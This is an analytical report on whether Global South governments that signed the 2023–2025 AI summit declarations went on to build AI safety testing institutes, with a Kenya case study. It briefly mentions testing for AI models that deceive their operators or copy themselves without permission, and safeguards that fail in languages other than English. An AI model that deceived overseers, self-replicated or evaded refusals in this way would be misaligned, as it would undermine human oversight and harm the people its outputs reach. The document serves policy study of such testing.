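# Did Global South governments that signed the AI summit declarations build safety institutions at home?

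## What the summit texts asked for and who signed them

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and a fourth followed in New Delhi in 2026. At each of the first three, governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America signed a joint text on AI alongside much richer countries.

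There are two questions about what those governments then built at home. Does each country have a public body able to test AI systems, and if so, did signing help bring it about? Both answers depend on what the governments had agreed to do, which was rather little. The texts are political statements, not treaties, and no court can enforce them. When the EU's member states prepared to endorse the Paris text, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) listed the item as approval of an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

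### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which focuses mainly on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories warn that these models could do catastrophic harm if people deliberately misuse them or fail to control them, and they single out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, contains only a short passage on what governments themselves should do. The signatories set a two-part agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing risk-based policies in each country. Under the second part, they list evaluation metrics, "tools for safety testing" and "developing relevant public sector capability". This is the closest the declaration comes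 to promising testing capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, methods and access to models that a government needs to evaluate AI systems itself.

The promise is weak, since the signatories name no body to be founded, no budget and no date. They describe what their agenda "will focus on" and add that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. They place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, on the companies that develop frontier models. They "welcome" policies that could help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity, but none commits to funding them.

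A separate statement with fewer participants has firmer wording. The British chair issued it after the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies on the summit's second day, and the UK government published it as *Safety Testing* (2023). Under the statement, governments plan, "depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". The listed participants include Singapore but not China, India or any government from Africa or Latin America. A small group of states would do the testing, look to support testing capability in developing countries "as appropriate", and plan to share results with countries where companies deploy a model.

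### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three government texts in two days. The two that deal most directly with safety institutes have hardly any Global South signatories.

Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it mentioned institutes. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" among themselves to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, but this wording does not oblige any of them to start new efforts.

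The leaders annexed to the declaration a second text, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It commends the creation of institutes and lists steps participants "may" take together, such as exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models. It also records a "shared ambition to develop an international network", the phrase from the summit that turned out to matter most for institutes.

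The same eleven parties signed both texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They were also the eleven participants in the safety testing session at Bletchley. No Global South government signed either text, unless Singapore is counted as one.

The third text is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, signed by 27 countries and the EU. The Australian government reproduced it in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Two of its clauses concern testing. In the first, ministers recognise an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", but only for frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. The clause had no practical application for a government with no frontier developer on its territory, such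 as Rwanda's.

In the other clause, the ministers plan to use "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions" to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also recognise a need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A minister who signs a sentence about "our" institutes seems to accept that the country has one or soon will. But because the clause also allows "other relevant institutions", a signatory could meet it through a ministry, regulator or standards bureau without founding anything new.

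The Ministerial Statement gives a date for only one undertaking. The ministers hoped to develop proposals on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks become severe, before the Paris summit. Negotiators and scientists could do this work without a new public body.

Brazil and China are not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, though the hosts noted that China had taken part in person. Mexico, which was not on the Bletchley list, is listed.

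### Paris, February 2025

The Paris text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, had many more signatories and dealt much less with safety. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The statement's priorities are access to AI, the digital divide, market concentration, jobs, energy use and international cooperation.

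The Paris statement contains nothing on safety testing, model evaluation or safety institutes. Its signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Its main provision on public capability is a new Public Interest AI platform, which is to support technical assistance and capacity building in areas including audit and computing power. So a government that signed only in Paris, as South Africa's and Senegal's did, made no promise about testing and is not breaking one if it has no institute today.

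The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, as Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Both already had safety institutes, so whether a government signed is a poor guide to what it has built. That day, the French presidency left the text open for more countries to sign, which may explain why published lists of signatories differ in length.

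The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), dated 10 November 2026, is a later, separate text with a similar title. Canada joined it along with other countries and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). None of the three summits produced an appeal like the one reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

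### The signatories side by side

Twelve governments at Bletchley belong to the Global South, broadly defined. The summary below combines the official lists and adds Singapore for comparison.

| Government | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris Statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Yes |
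| Chile | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | Yes | Yes |
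| Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay | No | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the twelve signed the Bletchley declaration, the ministerial statement in Seoul and the Paris statement: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. If repeated signing reflects real intent, these countries should be the most likely to have an institute. Brazil and China never signed a text that refers to "our AI safety institutes", so the texts give less reason to expect one from them. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Serbia also signed in Paris, but only some writers would count them as part of the Global South.

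"Global South" has no agreed boundary, and the doubtful cases here are large ones. China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore all belong to or work with the Group of 77, the caucus of developing countries at the United Nations, but in AI they look quite different from most developing countries. The British hosts listed China with the United States among the "leading AI nations" in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Companies from China and the Middle East were among the 16 that signed a separate set of safety commitments in Seoul. The Gulf states can pay for a testing body without outside help, but Rwanda and Kenya may not be able to.

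Singapore is the hardest country to classify. It was among the states offering help at Bletchley, signed both leaders' texts in Seoul, and already had a designated safety institute by then. If it were counted as part of the Global South, it would be the region's only early success as of May 2024. It is better to leave it out because it took part in the summits as a donor. China and the Gulf states can be included as long as their results are not averaged with those of countries with far less money.

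### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The British institute is the usual model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists its three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

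The institute's main job is to evaluate AI models. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also try to break its safeguards, study its effects on society, and look for signs that it could deceive its operators or copy itself without permission. Britain argued that the state should do this because companies were running most such tests themselves and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

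*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies together as technical government institutions that had a safety mandate but no regulatory powers, and whose work centred on evaluations. Britain had committed around £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute had announced that it would not do research and development, and planned to draw on evaluations from abroad.

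A public body counts as a safety institution if it has technical staff whose task is to evaluate advanced AI, whatever it is called. Singapore turned an existing Digital Trust Centre into its institute, and the EU's AI Office does similar work while also regulating the market. An ethics council, a data protection authority or a ministry of digital affairs does not qualify just because its remit includes AI, though any of them could house a unit that qualifies.

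The British case also shows that a signatory's safety institute need not be a result of signing. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls the summits "primarily discussion-based", yet counts national safety institutes, "including in the UK and US", among their early achievements. The summit may have sped up the British institute, but signing the declaration cannot have started it. The prime minister had announced the institute the week before the delegates arrived at Bletchley, and it grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023.

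### The network of institutes

The Seoul Statement of Intent set out an ambition for an international network of AI safety institutes. At the time, the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* described the future members as publicly backed institutions similar to Britain's own. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, representatives met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

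The members' mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), sets out four areas of work: advancing research on the risks of advanced systems, developing common testing practices (possibly with joint exercises), seeking shared ways of interpreting the results, and including countries "at all levels of development" by sharing information and tools. The statement sets no common budget and requires no testing. It describes those present as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a government could join with an office but no institute. This matters for Kenya, the only member that had not signed the Statement of Intent on which the network builds.

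The network kept that name for about a year. After a meeting in San Diego, the UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, confirmed the change to International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped "Safety", and the work concentrated on how to measure AI systems well. Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the members had agreed on some principles by February 2026. One was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

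In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, for third-party evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also cites a paper by the French institute on testing with limited time, money and computing power. The institute recommends settling first which decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where they pick up a signal. This is useful to a government starting small. But the network still had the same ten members as at its launch twenty months earlier, with only one from Africa and none from Latin America.

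### Six stages from nothing to published tests

Most of these countries have got part of the way to having a safety institute, so recording only whether they have one would hide differences in their progress. A scale from 0 to 5 distinguishes a mention in a strategy document from a working laboratory.

- Stage 0, nothing. The government's published strategies, bills and budgets contain no plan for a body to evaluate advanced AI. This is evidence from silence, and it would miss a unit inside an intelligence service.
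- Stage 1, a mention in a strategy. An official strategy names a safety institute or an equivalent testing function as something the government intends to have; a minister's speech is not enough.
- Stage 2, a proposal in a draft policy or bill. The draft has to give the body at least a task or a place in government.
- Stage 3, formal creation. A law, decree, cabinet decision or ministerial order sets up the body, or gives an existing one the job of evaluating AI.
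- Stage 4, money and staff. Both are necessary: a budget line or a grant that has reached the body, and technical people in post.
- Stage 5, published test results. The body has issued findings on identifiable AI systems and explained how it got them. Guidelines, training courses and conferences do not count.

Membership in the network does not by itself place a government at any stage, because the members admit offices as well as institutes. Dates matter as much as stages. If a government planned its institute before November 2023, signing the Bletchley declaration cannot explain that plan, whatever stage the institute later reaches.

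The top of the scale is hard to reach even for rich countries. Based on evidence Araujo and colleagues gathered in October 2024, Britain's institute was at stage 5 and was the only one of the first three institutes to have published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The American institute was at stage 4. Japan's was at stage 3 or slightly above, since its funding was unclear. Canada had announced C$50 million for an institute but had given no public update on it, and announcing money without a functioning body falls short of stage 4.

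## Three answers: signing built institutions, signing was symbolic, or institutes are the wrong measure

Suppose a government signed at Bletchley in 2023 and has since done no more than mention a safety institute in its national strategy, which is stage 1 on the scale. Some observers would call that a slow start, and others would call it an empty gesture. A third group would say the country never had a good reason to build a laboratory for frontier models. These answers lead to different expectations about dates, budgets and published tests.

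The process view is that signing draws a government into meetings and relationships that lead to institutions. The symbolic view is that governments signed for the sake of their standing and changed nothing at home. The local-priorities view is that an institute on the British model suits rich countries, and that signatories were right to deal first with fraud, bias, poor access, AI that works badly in local languages, and the treatment of the workers who label data for AI companies. The right answer could differ by country, for example between Kenya and Indonesia.

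### How a signature could lead to an institution

Britain hosted the summit, and its technology minister at the time, Michelle Donelan, called the declaration "the start of a new global effort to build public trust", according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, an article from an African technology news outlet. Her government also expected results in the countries that signed. It predicted an "enduring legacy" that would include "informing national and international risk-based policies across these countries", in a statement quoted in Wood's (2023) *International deal to mitigate AI risks rings a little hollow*.

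Ministers from the signatory states talked more about opportunity. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, told the summit that AI was a historic chance for global development and that governments had to keep its development safe, ethical and inclusive. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, wanted her country to become Africa's leading place for testing and developing "trustworthy AI technologies". She was describing a national policy from April 2023, months before the summit. Neither minister promised a testing body in the remarks Condia quoted. On the process view, this hardly matters, because the pressure to build one comes after signing.

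The best-known account of how such pressure works comes from two political scientists, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "a responsible state", and they divide its spread into three phases:

- **Emergence.** Committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. They usually work through an organisation that gives them access to officials and the press.
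- **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted the standard, others follow quickly. They want to belong, they want to look legitimate abroad and to their own citizens, and their leaders want to think well of themselves.
- **Internalisation.** Officials follow the norm out of habit, and people stop arguing about it.

Their main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, adopted it in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but later adopters often faced no such pressure. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

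For AI, Britain would be the norm entrepreneur and the summits its platform. A ministry sends the same few officials to each meeting, where they get to know staff from the institutes in London and Singapore. The officials receive invitations to joint exercises, and before each summit someone has to write down what their country has done since the last one. Finnemore and Sikkink draw here on older research about European integration, which held that repeated joint work on technical tasks builds trust and gradually changes what the participants want. New procedures can therefore bring governments closer together without anyone planning it.

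They also cite a study of the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the work and like-minded ecologists then filled the posts. A safety institute could start the same way, with a handful of engineers in a ministry who want one. In budget talks, the engineers could point out that their minister signed the declaration, since people who hold a minority position at home often cite an international norm to strengthen their case.

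*The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, called safety institutes the most concrete outcome of the summit process so far. It listed Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France as having set one up, although Canada's government had reported only a promise of money. None of the twelve Global South signatories is on the list. Brookings also described the Seoul Declaration as an agreement to create or expand institutes, but in the actual text leaders only supported efforts already under way. The list is decent evidence that the summits helped rich governments to coordinate, but no evidence that signing had the same effect in Nigeria or Indonesia.

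The theory also gives little reason to expect change in a country before a norm reaches its tipping point, unless people there are already campaigning for it. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely tips into a cascade before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, roughly one in seven UN members. The Paris statement came close to a third with 58 countries, but by then the governments had dropped testing from the text. The network of institutes, a better guide to who has adopted the norm, has nine countries and the European Commission as members.

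Two of their other conditions also count against a strong effect. Clear, specific norms tend to do better than vague ones, and the Bletchley signatories named no body, budget or date. Some states are also "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, such as the producers of land mines. The United States is surely critical for frontier AI, and it declined to sign in Paris.

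The process view is believable only in a modest form, in which signing should matter slowly and unevenly, and mostly where officials kept attending and somebody at home already wanted an institute. Kenya, which has a seat in the network, is the obvious place to look for this effect.

### Why a government might sign and build nothing

Wood, a telecoms journalist, argued the opposite on the summit's second day. He accepted that the declaration was progress, but the only practical steps he found were research funding and the British institute. The rest of the plan was to meet again. He argued that international cooperation makes for good publicity, and that the meetings would produce nothing more without clear strategies "backed by funding". He compared them with the yearly United Nations climate summits, where governments repeat the same messages about emissions while temperatures keep rising.

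Signing took little effort and brought governments publicity. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley, and Condia opened its report with that fact, above a photograph of the Nigerian and Rwandan ministers among other technology leaders. A government that wants investors to see its country as a technology hub gains from such a picture, whether or not anyone in the ministry plans to test a model.

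This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's expectation that states insecure about their status will take up new norms most eagerly. They cite research suggesting that some developing countries buy high-tech weapons more for prestige than for fighting. But they also expect insecure states to adopt norms more thoroughly. A wish for standing could lead a government to sign and do nothing more, or to build an institute that others will admire. Evidence that a government signed for prestige therefore does not establish whether it built an institute.

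The classic source on what might happen next is *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a work of sociology that distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, job titles, programmes and stated goals) from its daily work. Organisations often adopt a structure because society regards it as proper, which brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. A company may employ economists whose forecasts nobody reads or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers an excuse if a plan fails.

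When the proper structure does not suit an organisation's actual work, the organisation can let the two diverge, which is called decoupling. Its goals become vague and it avoids collecting awkward data. Meyer and Rowan cite hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. They conclude that such organisations try to minimise inspection and evaluation because the results might expose the gap between structure and work.

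Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a decoupled government would announce an institute, appoint a director, hold conferences and publish principles, but would not publish tests. The institute would stay at stage 3, because producing results on named systems requires real staff and lets others check its work. The theory also explains why outsiders might not complain. Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies and boards of trustees commonly accept credentials and stated goals at face value. Summit hosts have a similar incentive, since a long list of signatories makes the summit look successful. The governments also agreed on no procedure for checking what each of them did afterwards.

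People who call the declarations symbolic often fail to distinguish between a government that signs and then does nothing, staying at stage 0 or 1, and one that builds an institute for show. The argument about hospitals and schools concerns institutions built for show, and it does not explain why a country would have no institute at all. Meyer and Rowan describe an intermediate case, in which organisations fend off criticism by promising reform. A ministry that announces the same planned institute in one strategy after another would fit that description, though with each promise it also admits that the present arrangements fall short.

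The symbolic view also has weaknesses. The theory is based on American schools, hospitals and companies, and a national government answers to many more people than a school does. Meyer and Rowan also deny that ceremony is fraud. They argue that people who take part in displays of confidence commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that some do a lot of real work to avoid embarrassment. An official with an impressive title but no staff may well try to hire some, which is closer to the process view.

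A government may also sign sincerely but lack the money to build an institute. Rwanda earmarked about $76.5 million over five years for its entire AI policy, according to Condia, while Britain committed around £100 million to one institute. The absence of a Rwandan institute of that size is therefore weak evidence of whether Rwanda meant what it signed. Lack of money is not a complete excuse, though, because the American institute's $10 million would be roughly an eighth of Rwanda's sum. Signing would look more clearly symbolic if a government spent heavily on AI but did not fund testing.

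The declarations committed governments to so little that critics can't easily accuse any signatory of breaking a promise, and calling most of them hypocritical would be too strong.

### Why an institute might be the wrong thing to look for

Some writers reject institutes as the measure. Chinasa Okolo, who founded the research organisation Technecultura, and Mubarak Raji, a Nigerian lawyer, write about the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) credits the British, Korean and French summits with notable progress towards safety institutes, but finds a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in them. They argue that inclusion should mean a significant part in originating agreements, which a government does not get by being invited to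 sign a finished text. If they are right, it is odd to judge Nigeria by how faithfully it carried out a plan that other governments drew up.

They start by noting that most of these countries depend on AI systems that companies elsewhere designed and trained on data from Western settings, and that these systems often fit local conditions badly. Many people cannot use them at all. Okolo and Raji cite International Telecommunication Union figures that put internet use at 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide. A health ministry in this position may reasonably worry more about a diagnostic tool that fails on the country's patients, or never reaches them, than about a frontier model that deceives its developers.

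African governments have drawn up their own list of dangers. The African Union released a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and Okolo and Raji describe its four groups of risk:

- **Environmental risks** include electronic waste, carbon emissions and the demands of data centres on water supplies.
- **System-level risks** include bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
- **Structural risks** include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
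- **Risks to African values** include disinformation, damage to democracy and human rights, and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

Nothing in these groups closely matches the risks of biological weapons and loss of control that worried the drafters at Bletchley. African governments have also supported African declarations far more widely than the Bletchley one, which three of them signed. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, along with a proposed $60 billion fund for new companies and infrastructure. A proposed fund, however, could be called symbolic just as easily as a proposed institute.

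Latin American governments had likewise started their own process. In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, Chile hosted a ministerial summit that produced the Santiago Declaration. The declaration centres on human rights, inequality, regional needs and cultural heritage, and follows principles from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Chile therefore already had an agenda that did not centre on frontier models when it signed at Bletchley. It went on to lead a working group on a proposed intergovernmental AI council for the region.

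India's position was different again. In December 2023 it hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, where 29 countries adopted a declaration. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, found that this declaration was more favourable to innovation than the Bletchley one and implied that some compromises on safety might be necessary.

Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, has a deeper objection to the summit agenda. He argues that "safety" usually means that a system works as intended, resists attackers and does nothing visibly undesirable. In his example, an AI system rejects a woman's job application for reasons linked to her gender or race. The system has not malfunctioned or been hacked, and if it gives no reason, she may never learn that she has grounds for complaint. Testing whether a system helps with cyberattacks would not find this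 harm, and calling the system safe could give it "a veneer of safety". He has the same worry about racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that sets gig workers' pay to maximise a platform's profits.

Deepak P.'s remedy is more openness about a system's code, training data and objectives, and about the reasons for each decision. His criticism is strong against the agenda of late 2023. It is weaker now that the network's members advise evaluators to consider different languages and cultures, and the British institute's remit included effects on society from the start. But changing the list of priorities does not by itself protect the woman who applied for the job. Deepak P. is equally critical of the New Delhi declaration, where he found generous language about human rights and hardly any practical steps.

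Research groups in the Global South have begun to work on the alternatives. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a new hub at the University of Cape Town, where researchers and community organisations are building registers of the harms that AI does to women and girls. The centre, a South African research organisation, also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026. The network's fifteen members include ITS Rio in Brazil, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. They plan community-led assessments and want to collect evidence of harm where people use the systems. This is closer to keeping accident records than to testing models in a laboratory, but both are ways of finding out what goes wrong.

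These bodies are not government institutions, however, and British and Canadian public money pays for the Cape Town hub. They show that researchers in these countries have a different agenda, but not whether the governments that signed have acted on it.

### When adapting a norm counts as following it

The local-priorities view also has a theory behind it. Research on norms has tended to neglect non-Western actors, according to *Who Are the Norm Makers?* (Acharya, 2014). Acharya's earlier *How Ideas Spread* (2004) offered a remedy in the concept of localisation, in which local actors actively rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. They may graft it onto a norm they already hold and may prune away the parts that do not fit. Acharya took the concept from histories of Southeast Asia, whose rulers borrowed Indian ideas of kingship to strengthen their own authority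 without giving up older beliefs about it.

Acharya's modern evidence comes from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In the early 1990s its members faced a proposal for a regional security body, based on a European idea of "common security". They adapted it, began formal security talks among themselves and put ASEAN at the centre of a new institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. Later in the decade they faced a proposal to involve themselves more in one another's internal problems. This conflicted with the rule of non-interference on which they had built ASEAN, and it produced only a few weak instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how far local actors could fit each proposal to what they already believed.

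He names several conditions that favour localisation. People must still respect existing institutions, though they may find them inadequate for new problems. It must be possible to attach the foreign idea to a local one, and the result should raise the standing of local institutions. The idea also needs "insider proponents", credible local people whose audience does not see them as agents of outsiders. An AI institute that depends on a foreign donor and a foreign template could easily fail that last condition.

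A recognisable sign of localisation is an existing institution that takes on new tasks and creates new instruments for them while keeping its original goals. In AI, this might be a data protection authority that starts auditing hiring software for bias, or a standards bureau that checks whether speech recognition works in Yoruba, neither of which would turn up in a search limited to bodies called "AI Safety Institute".

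But pruning counts as localisation only if it leaves the core of the norm in place. Otherwise, the local actors have in effect rejected the norm. The core of the Bletchley passage on public capability was surely that governments should be able to check AI systems themselves instead of trusting the developers. A government that keeps checking but changes which harms it checks for has localised that norm, while one that keeps only the word "safety" and spends the money on start-ups has in effect rejected it.

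The declarations are worded so loosely that symbolic signing is hard to tell apart from adaptation to local priorities. Zimmermann, who studied how Guatemalans adapted international rule-of-law norms, found that more precise global norms leave less leeway in local translation. Bletchley's wording is loose enough that a government can present almost any AI policy as its local version. The local-priorities view therefore needs a stricter test than the declarations provide, and independent checking is the natural candidate.

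### Severe risks from imported models

The main reply to the local-priorities view is that a model can harm a country that did not build it. A criminal can use an American or Chinese model against a bank in Nairobi as easily as against one in London, and the bank in Nairobi may have fewer people to defend it. Brookings also pointed to the spread of capable open-source models, which anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer's government can do little to protect people in other countries.

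African researchers make a version of this argument. A paper from the Global Center on AI Governance sets out an African agenda for AI safety, and it lists cybercrime and threats to critical sectors alongside bias, surveillance, disinformation and job losses. The paper warns that the continent's social, economic and political conditions may amplify these harms. It also identifies significant gaps in safety infrastructure and in the capacity to govern AI. These concerns are hard to reconcile with the idea that testing capacity is a luxury for rich countries.

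Local priorities and frontier risks overlap when safeguards fail in local languages. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, it has both a gap in language coverage and a failed frontier safeguard. The developers may never notice the fault, and Nigerian testers would be better placed than British ones to find it. In cases like this, governments mostly don't have to choose between local priorities and frontier risks.

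Not every country necessarily needs its own institute. A small state could rely on the test results that some governments at Bletchley planned to share. Neighbours could also pool their experts, and Okolo and Raji suggest regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Still, somebody in the government has to be able to read a foreign test report, notice that it covered only English, and ask for more. That takes a few technical people with a clear task and steady pay, which is more than a paragraph in a strategy but far less than what Britain built.

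### What each answer predicts

The three views differ most usefully in what they lead one to expect from the public record.

| Evidence | Process view | Symbolic view | Local-priorities view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Plans for a testing body first appear after November 2023 and advance after further meetings | Announcements cluster around summits and little follows | Work follows domestic events and regional agreements, and some of it began before Bletchley |
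| Budgets | Small sums at first, then a regular budget line | No money, or money only for events and travel | Money for local languages, data protection, skills and access |
| Mandates | A duty to evaluate advanced AI, in terms close to the summit texts | Broad aims with no duty to test anything | New duties for existing bodies, such as auditing for bias or fraud |
| Test results | Late, and perhaps first through joint exercises | None | Findings on systems in local use, seldom on frontier models |

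On its own, timing is the weakest of these tests. Interest in AI rose almost everywhere after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so a plan from 2024 may have had nothing to do with a summit. Early dates are more informative. Rwanda had its policy in April 2023, and Nigeria's minister disclosed his plan for a national strategy that August, continuing work his predecessor had started. Signing in November cannot have caused either one, though it could have led the two governments to add a safety body later.

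Spending and test results are harder to dismiss. One published evaluation that a signatory funded itself would be strong evidence against the symbolic view for that country. The process view would be weaker if the seven governments that signed at all three summits had made no more progress than the others. If signatories have audited neither frontier models nor the hiring, credit and welfare systems that their citizens encounter, the local-priorities view becomes an excuse for inaction.

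The explanations governments give are another clue. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms prompt states to justify their actions. The United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which showed that it recognised a norm against them. Similarly, a government that explains why it has no safety institute, or why another body does the job, is treating the institute as something others expect of it. Giving no explanation would suggest that the government does not yet recognise such a norm.

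Supporters of the process view also need to set a deadline, because otherwise they could answer any lack of progress with "not yet". Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach its tipping point, but Singapore had designated an institute within about six months of Bletchley. Three years seems long enough to expect a funded team in at least one or two of the seven repeat signatories, though it may be too short to expect published results.

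### Where the three answers part

The disagreement starts with what counts as a safety institution. Supporters of the process view and the symbolic view can both accept the narrow definition behind the six stages, which requires technical staff who evaluate advanced AI. Supporters of the local-priorities view object that this definition leaves out bodies such as a data protection authority that audits hiring software. It would be fair to use the narrow definition to place countries on the scale and to record any independent testing of other AI systems separately, since a country could score low on the scale and still have done something worthwhile.

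Budget documents, job advertisements and published evaluations can show whether money and testing followed an announcement, at least where governments release them. The process and symbolic views disagree most directly on this point, since both allow for an announcement but differ over what comes after it. A new institute with no staff supports the symbolic view for now, but a first budget line a year later would change that.

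The last dispute, over whether the same thing would have happened without the signature, is the hardest to settle. Even a well-funded institute that publishes good tests might have been built without the Bletchley declaration, because the governments that sign may be the ones that would have acted anyway (the selection effect). To show that signing helped, a supporter of the process view needs evidence such as a cabinet paper that cites the declaration, or a plan that officials drafted after working with another country's institute. Finding a similar country that neither signed nor built an institute would also help.

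## Kenya: from a seat in the network to a proposed institute

If joining the summits leads governments to build institutions, Kenya is the most likely place to see it. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris statement. In November 2024 Kenya also became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although it had no institute of its own. The government has since proposed one twice, first in a single line of a March 2025 strategy and then in more detail in a July 2026 draft policy. It had not created one by early December 2026.

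### A member without an institute

Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, represented the country at the network's first meeting in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) carried the launch announcement, which described the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". This wording covered Kenya, since an envoy's office can facilitate evaluation by arranging it and attending meetings about it, without employing anyone who could test a model. Kenya was probably not the only member without an institute, since Australia was also missing from Brookings's 2024 list of countries that had one.

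State media presented the seat mainly as an honour. Kenya News Agency called it a historic step. The state broadcaster, KBC, wrote of a "prestigious group of nations" in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* and said that taking part showed Kenya's commitment to a safer AI future. The symbolic view predicts this kind of publicity, but governments also publicise memberships that they take seriously.

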